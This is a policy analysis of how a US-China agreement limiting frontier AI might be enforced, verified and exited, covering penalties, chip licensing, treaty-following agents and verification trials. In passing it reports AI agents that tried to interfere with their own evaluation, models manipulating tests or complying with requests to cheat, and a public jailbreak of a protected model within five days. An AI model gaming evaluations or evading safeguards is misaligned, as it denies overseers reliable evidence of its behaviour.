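Negotiators could also reverse the effect of a veto, as they did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any participant could report a serious failure to comply, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto would therefore restore the sanctions instead of blocking them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI agreement could provide that if a council member blocks an inspection of its own site, the other member may suspend some of its limits after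 a fixed number of days. The accused state could still refuse access, but it would know the consequence in advance.

### What could follow a violation

| Response | Who can block it | How a violator can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Nobody | Denial, especially if the evidence is secret |
| Loss of chip supply | Countries that make chips and equipment | Smuggling, rented chips, its own factories |
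| Trade measures | Each government whose cooperation they need | Retaliation and other trading partners |
| Suspended obligations | Nobody | A head start large enough to survive a race |
| Security Council referral | Any of the five permanent members | Its own veto or an ally's |
| Force | Nobody, if a state acts alone | Hidden sites, or the threat of nuclear war |

Publicizing a violation is quick and takes few resources, but the accuser may lose an intelligence source. It is also the main deterrent left if states cannot physically stop each other's chips from running. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that great powers would then comply mostly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is worth more if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries that lack it, but Finke is uncertain whether they will.

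Cutting off chips would hurt the violator more, but slowly, because it would keep the chips it has. At current growth rates, its share of world computing capacity would fall by about 70% in a year, but it could finish a forbidden run in days. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists other weaknesses in export controls, including smuggling, uneven enforcement by allies and the cost to American companies.

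The United States already restricts China's supply of chips, so it has less left to withdraw. To use chips as a penalty, it would first have to sell China more of them, and it has not settled on a policy. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over the export controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects a policy between the two.

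China can respond to trade measures with its own. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* lists access to Chinese critical minerals and magnets, and an end to China's boycott of American soybeans, among the Trump administration's immediate concerns. A tariff imposed to punish a forbidden training run could therefore cost American farmers and manufacturers a lot of money, and a government might hesitate to impose it for a violation the public could not see.

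A state can suspend its own obligations without help from others. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to suspend or end it. If the treaty has more parties, a state may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a breakout in AI probably would. The convention normally requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency.

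A state can respond to a violation by suspending only part of an agreement. After Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, the United States withheld some of the treaty data it owed Russia in response, but both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads. An AI agreement could let the injured state exceed the training cap by as much as the violator had. This would be less dangerous than an unrestricted race, but it would leave both states with models that the agreement was meant to prevent.

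The Security Council could act against a small state, as it did against North Korea after the nuclear test of 2006, but not against the United States, China or most of their close allies, because the United States or China would veto the resolution.

Unlike most arms control treaties, the draft by Scher and colleagues explicitly permits force. It allows military strikes, seizure of chips and sabotage by cyberattack to stop the development of superintelligence, normally after sanctions and diplomacy have failed. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and may not use the action to take territory or change a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including Stuxnet, the software that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

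These safeguards are weak in the cases that matter most. The council reviews each action afterwards, but the United States or China could block a finding against its own attack. A state outside the treaty has not promised not to retaliate. The draft also justifies early strikes as self-defence, but the UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments reject a broader reading. A strike on Chinese or American data centres would risk nuclear war, so the threat is believable mainly against weaker states.

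### Building compliance into chips and software

Governments could avoid some of these decisions if a violator's chips simply stopped. Scher and colleagues mention a licensing system in which new chips run only while several parties keep approving them. A version for two countries might work like this:

1. Every chip leaves the factory with a counter and with the public keys of both governments, which let it recognise their signatures.
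2. The chip runs for a fixed period, then asks for a new licence.
3. Each government checks the inspection reports for that site and signs the licence or refuses.
4. Without both signatures, the chip shuts down.

The licence would have to last less than a month, since a large cluster could finish a forbidden run in that time. Existing chips would need other equipment, and a state with good engineers might remove the lock from chips it holds.

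The main objection is that such a lock gives a rival power over far more than forbidden training. The same chips may serve hospitals, banks and armed forces, and Beijing or Washington could withhold a signature in a dispute over Taiwan. A third key-holder would help if any two signatures were enough, because neither rival could then stop the other's chips alone. But the third party would have to decide whenever the rivals disagreed, and both would pressure it. Scher and colleagues also mention mutual kill switches, which would let each side permanently shut off the other's clusters. Those seem worse in a crisis, since a false alarm could destroy equipment that took years to build.

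*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building the constraint into AI agents instead. The agents would follow their government's instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. Suppose the treaty prohibits attacks on power grids, and an officer tells an agent to map the controls of a foreign electricity company. The agent would find the relevant clause, consider whether mapping counts as part of an attack, check any rulings by the treaty's arbitrators and estimate the chance of a breach. It would refuse if that chance exceeded a level set in advance.

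This would remove an excuse for treaty violations. An agent that is loyal to its government but ignores the law might break a treaty without an explicit order, and the government could deny responsibility. The article cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. Agents that refused such requests could also reduce the need for intrusive inspections.

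But a rival would need proof that the obedient agents were the ones in use. Checking whether recorded replies came from a tested model would help only on systems that inspectors can reach. A state could also give the forbidden task to a department that the treaty did not cover.

Researchers also cannot yet be sure that such an agent applies the law it describes. In experiments the article reports, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could explain the correct way to identify customary international law but had reached their own answers through a general literature search. The agents may still be useful for routine compliance, such as checking export licences, where a mistake would not decide who wins a race.

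### Bringing in reluctant states

A government that expects to do better without an agreement has no reason to accept any of these arrangements. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will refuse any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", presumably holding back China's AI development, to get a deal that binds both countries. Their subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests that the United States would give up throttling in return for a shared slowdown.

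The threat of throttling is meant to make the alternative to a deal worse. If China valued a proposed deal at 2 and an unrestricted race at 2.5, it would refuse the deal. If throttling reduced the value of the race to 1.5, China would accept, provided it believed the throttling would then end.

Several objections apply:

- The United States may lack the means. Schiffer (2026), in *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI.
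- China may care less about the frontier than Americans assume. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) warned against projecting the American fixation with it onto China. Chinese companies lead in open models, which even major American companies run on their own servers, and these cheap alternatives weaken American leverage.
- China may sign and then cheat. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* considers its willingness to make and keep robust safety commitments low.

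The last objection supports better verification as much as it counts against a deal. The first objection is harder to answer, because an ineffective threat gives China a reason to build its own supply and little reason to bargain. Lohn's point makes the outcome harder to predict, because a China that cares less about being first might accept a slowdown more readily but would also have less to fear from throttling.

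Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that the fear that China would win if the United States slowed down rests on a misreading of Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. If Vagle is right, Washington could risk slowing down a little before it had secured every concession.

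In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two governments start with the disasters neither wants. They would agree on early warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual rise in chip use. When these signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified development work would slow or pause. Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, thinks perfect verification is impossible. The aim would be to make cheating easy enough to detect, and harmful enough to the cheater, that complying is the better choice.

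That task force gets results without a treaty or much trust. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. But it has trouble with large powers. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not then blacklist Russia, despite Ukraine's request.

Wagman's brakes should be easier to accept than a fixed cap because both countries could keep developing AI until a sign appeared. But the signs are harder to monitor than a cap because most appear inside laboratories. Some may already have appeared. Wagman cites accelerating AI-assisted research and the OpenAI agents that tried to interfere with their own evaluation. Negotiators would have to set each trigger above the current level, or the agreement would begin with the pause that both governments are reluctant to accept. The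 Council on Foreign Relations' doubt about Chinese compliance also applies here.

The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests a gentler start, in which the two governments would find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. This requires no threat, but it would not show whether either government would accept a limit.

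To bring in countries besides the United States and China, Scher and colleagues would offer security and access to AI infrastructure, deny chips to countries that stayed out, and use sanctions if necessary. They estimate that a deal between those two alone might last a couple of years before another country caught up. Taiwan could take part without China having to recognise it as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States.

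A promise to share the benefits of AI might attract poorer countries. However, *Treaty-Following AI* points out that as the leading country's advantage grows, the others lose the power to make it keep that promise. The paper proposes binding the leading country's AI agents to the sharing agreement, but this depends on the same unproven technology. Handing over chips or computing time at the start would be more convincing than promising a share of profits ten years later.

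### When to loosen the limits

A cap that made sense when states adopted it may later be too strict or too loose. Finke distinguishes conditions for relaxing a limit, for instance by raising a compute cap, from conditions for ending the agreement entirely. None of the treaties he surveys includes criteria for ending the treaty entirely. They mostly specify how long they last and how one state may leave.

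| Agreement | Duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until a party gave notice | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years at first, now unlimited | Three months | North Korea announced its exit in 2003; many states do not recognise it |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left |
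| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Ozone convention and protocol, 1985 and 1987 | No end date | One year, after the first four | Nobody has left |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, renewable for five | Six months | It expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, renewable for up to five | Three months | Russia suspended participation in 2023; it expired in 2026 |
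| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | One year, after the first three | The United States has left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | One year, longer for a state at war | Nobody has left |

Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X says three.

He grades seven possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training compute. He would give the most weight to accuracy, which means that the condition reflects the real level of risk even when companies try to game it. Next would come sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, in that order. The grades are his own judgements.

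| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so all parties must consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Exit after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
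| An organisation sets the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

As a condition for relaxing a treaty's limit, preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, scores best on accuracy, but someone has to decide how much progress is enough. Finke describes a company's test in which outsiders spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten harmful questions, and none got all ten answers. When the company opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that had accepted the original result would have relaxed its limit too early.

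Incident counts are easier to collect, but an opponent of relaxation could cause an incident on purpose, and a low count under strict limits is weak evidence of what would happen without those limits. A joint global project could develop AI more cautiously, but if relaxation required a particular country to take part, that country could delay it for everyone by staying out.

Finke recommends combining several options in a five-year agreement, with restrictions in force from the start. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

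What happens if the parties deadlock may matter more than how many years the limits last. Under Finke's plan, the limits lapse unless the parties agree to continue, so a government that wants to race need only refuse. Companies that expect this could spend the five years preparing for a restart. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date and can be amended only by consensus of its council, so either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely. A government should prefer this rule if it fears catastrophe, and Finke's if it fears being trapped in the treaty. Finke suggests that a subset of the parties could decide instead, which would ease the deadlock, but the excluded parties would be hard to persuade.

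### Leaving the agreement

States could omit a right to withdraw. Under the Vienna Convention, a party to a treaty with no exit clause may leave only if all the parties consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only if the parties did not foresee it. Finke thinks the most likely such change is that a country outside the agreement gets a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. Negotiators would certainly discuss that danger, so a court might well find that they had foreseen it. An explicit withdrawal clause would therefore be safer than relying on this rule.

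Finke would let a party leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice. He bases this period on a scenario in which an outsider that is far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. He thinks a member that notices should be free to resume development in time to stay ahead. He assumes that the limit roughly matches what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. The fastest plan for building a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest build-out of a frontier facility so far took about four. He uses the shorter time, which is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements.

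The calculation assumes that members discover the site as soon as work begins. A member that noticed it two months later would remain bound for two months after the outsider had finished building. Finke notes that construction may become faster, which would require an even shorter notice period, and that good monitoring of computing power might allow a longer one. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

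Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice because they are more worried about the state that leaves. That state would have to surrender or disable its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment before leaving, and other parties could still use force if it then pursued superintelligence. A small country might comply, but the United States or China would hardly dismantle its AI industry to exercise a legal right. A government facing that requirement might prefer to stay in the treaty and cheat.

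## Research and talks needed before enforcement can be settled

Deadlines and penalties make sense only if the parties know how reliable their evidence is. If a network tap raised a false alarm about forbidden training once in ten years, they might accept a clause that lifts the other side's limits within days of a report. The same clause would soon end the agreement if false alarms came every week. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, because no two rival governments have tried such equipment on each other. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) left the choice of a proportionate response to violations for future work, and two years later Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis still stopped at detection.

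Trials can supply the missing numbers, but they take a long time. If a device makes *n* checks on honest work without a false alarm, its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Hourly checks for 18 months, about 13,000 in total, would put the rate below about 1 in 4,400 if none raised a false alarm. At that rate, hourly checks across 1,000 data centres could still produce five false alarms a day. Counting an alarm only when a second, independent device with the same record agreed would reduce this to at most about one every two years. But if each device caught 90% of violations, the two together would confirm only 81%.

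### A paper by Chinese and Western researchers

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) examines what the two countries could verify together. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, published the paper on 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Its twelve Chinese and Western authors include Lu Chuanying, Wang Dong, Jeffrey Ding and Sören Mindermann.

Shih and colleagues draw lessons from past cooperation, then discuss how to turn a goal for AI governance into a concrete claim that someone can check. They compare three approaches to checking it, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. If the claim were that a cluster did nothing last month except answer customers' questions, oversight would presumably mean auditors who read the logs and question staff. The proof might be a zero-knowledge proof, and infrastructure would include taps and meters in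 the data centre. They call the approaches complementary, which seems right because each has a different drawback. Auditors would see the most secrets, proofs take a lot of computing, and equipment is useful only if both sides trust it.

They propose modest next steps: more research and testing, and discussions with public authorities and industry to find arrangements that both countries could accept. They also consider how to organise the research so that both countries trust the results. They caution that the methods vary in maturity, and present the work as preparation for more capable AI, which may require more ambitious measures.

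It matters that Chinese scholars helped write the paper. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that participants at a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley, California, concluded that mainland China had essentially no community working on verification for AI treaties. China does have a tradition of thinking about arms control verification, which Zhao (2022) reviewed from public sources in *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification*. Some scholars there now apply similar ideas to AI, though neither their work nor the paper commits the Chinese government to anything. Dong, for example, argues for repeatable tests, tamper-evident records and cryptographic proofs in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua University research centre.

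Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judged verification research well suited to cooperation between rivals. The field is small, and Saad Siddiqui co-wrote both that study and the Safe AI Forum paper, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between papers with no shared authors.

### What remains to be built and tested

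Barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, a count that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls optimistic. Funding is also short. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one family of chip-based methods in 2024 and, after announcements in 2025, expected another $2–10 million for such work. By comparison, a single rack-sized AI system costs over $3 million.

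Two companies are building trial systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with noise-tolerant recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing is fitting equipment to two servers, with 16 H100s in total, inside a government-funded research institute that runs real work on them. The institute's team will plan attacks on the equipment without showing Lucid the plan in advance. The attackers will try to forge attestations, falsify power readings, hide network traffic and tamper with the hardware.

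Lucid allows 18 months for this and acknowledges that the result will not be good enough for a treaty. Nobody knows how to scale the system from two servers to 100,000 chips, and installing so many devices securely is among the hardest parts. According to Lucid, Amodo reviewed the field and found good progress on algorithms, but rated the security of the recomputing servers, the reporting of results and the installation of taps as "not on track".

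The Institute for Progress wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would run a contest in which each team gets a cluster of less than one megawatt, enough for up to about a thousand H100 chips. The teams would make mock agreements, such as "only inference is allowed", and win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. The consortium would also build a complete data centre whose work outsiders could verify.

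*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Governments could introduce all of these checks in about a year, and they could also help monitor an agreement. The United States and China have some practice with such checks, because under a 2004 understanding American officials can visit Chinese buyers of controlled goods with the help of China's Commerce Ministry.

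| Work outstanding | Present state | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on exported chips | Proposed in detail | About one year |
| Measuring devices that both sides trust | Early prototypes | Tens of millions of dollars for an ideal prototyping cluster |
| Trial in a working data centre | Lucid's 16 chips | 18 months |
| Attacks by expert teams from both countries | No joint test yet | None |
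| A complete verifiable data centre | Proposed | Several pilots; no total cost |
| Verifying rules on data centre computing at scale | Not possible today | A few years of intense work |
| Verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Still limited after five years |

The last two estimates come from Harack and colleagues. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI, as Bessent described it, therefore concerns an area where more research may help relatively little.

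Baker and colleagues would run pilots first, then bring in the world's best attackers, and only then start manufacturing, because the organisations needed for the last two steps have little time to spare. An 18-month trial that began in December 2026 would end in June 2028. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said his company aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Institute for Progress expects that governments wanting a deal before the equipment was ready would have to rely on intelligence, large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. The enforcement terms of such a deal would have to allow for slower and less certain evidence.

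Starting quickly also conflicts with earning other countries' trust. The Institute for Progress concedes that American government involvement might make them less confident in the equipment, but considers a quick start more important than their support. That approach could lose more time than it saves. If Chinese engineers had no part in the design, they would have to examine every component from the beginning, and might reject the equipment. Designs such as the one in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) could shorten that examination.

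Researchers disagree about whether good verification equipment would change any government's mind. Asked about a pause, US Vice-President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Verification would directly address that worry. But participants at the Berkeley workshop noted that governments currently seem to think the rewards of faster AI development outweigh the risks.

### How joint experiments prepared nuclear verification

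The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 was still not in force in the late 1980s, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to measure each other's explosions. Soviet officials preferred seismology, which requires little access to a test site. American officials preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, faster for a larger explosion, and an instrument on the surface records how quickly the cable shortens.

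In 1988 the two governments tried the methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The teams learned how each instrument performed, what equipment a visiting team could bring, and how the host could inspect it. A protocol signed in June 1990 allowed both methods for larger tests, and the treaty entered into force that December.

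The Pentagon's Project Vela began research on detecting nuclear tests in 1959, four years before the first test ban treaty. American and Soviet scientists later worked together on verification unofficially, before their governments did. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near Semipalatinsk. In July 1989 the same partners took radiation detectors aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea and detected a nuclear warhead on one of its missiles.

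An AI version could use two clusters of a thousand chips, one in each country. The host would run open models for 60 days, so that neither country exposed its best work. On 20 of those days, chosen by lot, it would add forbidden training. The visiting team would attach its own meters and taps and judge which days included the forbidden training. Both sides would then open the sealed schedule and count how many violations the team had caught and how often it had wrongly accused the host.

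By 1988, both governments had accepted the 150-kiloton ceiling and were arguing over how to check it, but governments have not yet agreed on a comparable limit for AI. Engineers therefore have to guess which claims a future treaty will need them to verify. Amodo and Lucid both ask governments and companies to specify those claims.

### What each kind of talk can settle

Official talks, unofficial expert dialogues and technical exchanges have different powers. Suppose the United States and China are considering whether each should install network taps in one of the other's data centres.

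| | Who takes part | What it can settle | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical exchange | Engineers from laboratories, companies and institutes | How often the tap misses a violation or raises a false alarm | Whether that error rate is acceptable |
| Unofficial dialogue, often called Track II | Scholars, scientists and former officials | A draft rule on where taps go and who may read the records | Whether either state adopts it |
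| Official talks | Government representatives | Access for inspectors, deadlines and the response to a violation | How well the tap works |

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign policy institute, recommends using the government dialogue to share information about emerging threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities, and using unofficial (Track II) talks for less sensitive subjects. The Institute for Progress wants the government dialogue to cover which verification technologies each country would use, and whether the other country or a third party should do the auditing.

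The official channel is narrower so far. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026), in *中美AI “拐点”？*, reported Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, as saying that the line for AI incidents was already operating as far as he knew. Godek and Elmgren would add subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, which would give engineers a regular way to bring their results to diplomats.

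The International Dialogues on AI Safety, run by the Safe AI Forum, are a leading example of unofficial talks. Scientists including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China have met in Britain, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai since October 2023. In Venice in September 2024, participants called for research that would let states verify safety claims made by developers and by other states. Governments can use wording from these talks that experts from both countries already support, but the talks cannot give inspectors access to buildings.

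Unofficial contacts can also end abruptly. In the 1990s American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together on protecting nuclear materials, and in July 1998 they demonstrated equipment for this in Beijing. The programme stopped after a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapons designs. Engineers who test each other's AI monitoring devices by attacking them would be even more exposed to such accusations, so they would need written permission from both governments and a clear list of what they may discuss.

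### Companies and joint restraint

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the idea into three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
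3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and pacing the frontier. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", so he would oppose the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted.

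Amodei's plan also keeps American export controls on chips, and the September essay promises more time for safety without giving up the American lead. That may win support in Washington, but it offers Beijing little. Singapore's *Lianhe Zaobao* (2026), in *既要防失控又不愿落后*, contrasts American technology leaders who want to slow down with China's preference for regulating AI while developing it faster. Amodei notes that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation for its own benefit.

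Other companies have been less specific. According to the Institute for Progress, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, have suggested they would support managing the pace. The institute finds "pacing" vague and would apply it only after automated research crossed a defined threshold of risk. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told CCTV that his company had discussed a basic "red telephone" between the two countries. Cankaya reported that Chinese companies mostly do not voice serious concerns about AI risk in public, but he could not tell whether they lack the concerns or just keep quiet. Any of these companies could obstruct an agreement by withholding logs, staff or access to servers.

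Amodei calls some forms of coordination between companies "legally challenging". The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals that agree to improve their products more slowly might break it even if their motive is safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 1978 an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected that defense. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology, with some exemptions.

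The antitrust risk depends on what companies do. A company may legally slow down by itself, and rivals may legally join in asking Congress for a limit. A 1993 US law reduces the risk of joint research, which could include work on taps and meters. A private agreement to cap training would carry the most risk. If a treaty set the cap and each country wrote it into law, companies would be following the law and would need no private agreement. The antitrust question therefore matters most before a treaty, when voluntary restraint is the only kind available.

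### Other groups that could block an agreement

**Chip makers** want to sell in many countries and can lose customers who suspect hidden controls in their chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and argued publicly against building in kill switches. Nvidia could also refuse to build in verification features, which is one reason to develop verification devices that attach to chips from outside.

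**Cloud providers** would have to let those devices handle live traffic, and they worry about delays and about exposing customers' secrets. But a provider that could prove what its chips were doing might win foreign customers who would otherwise keep sensitive work in their own countries.

**Governments without frontier laboratories** may host the chips that others rent, so an agreement would have a large gap if they kept inspectors out. They can also help build trust. From 2007, Britain and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, jointly developed equipment for checking warheads. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear state and Britain the inspector. The equipment hid the measurements and showed only whether an object passed the test. South Korea or Singapore could similarly help test AI meters.

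**Security agencies** can veto access to sensitive sites, but they also employ the best attackers. The Institute for Progress wants them to test the pilot data centre and admits that a contest between civilian teams could not match an attack by a hostile state. In a joint test, however, an agency that finds a flaw may keep it secret to use after the treaty starts. The parties could reduce the value of a hidden flaw by replacing devices at random and taking the old ones apart together.

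**The public** could force governments to act or stop them from acting. In a Gallup poll, a large majority of Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their area. Fourteen states are considering moratoriums, and New York has paused permits for the largest sites. The Institute for Progress fears that a serious accident would lead to broad bans instead of targeted limits, and that opposition to construction will weaken the American bargaining position. People who object to noise or higher electricity bills do not necessarily want a treaty with China, and a moratorium could also stop the pilot data centre that researchers need to test such a treaty.
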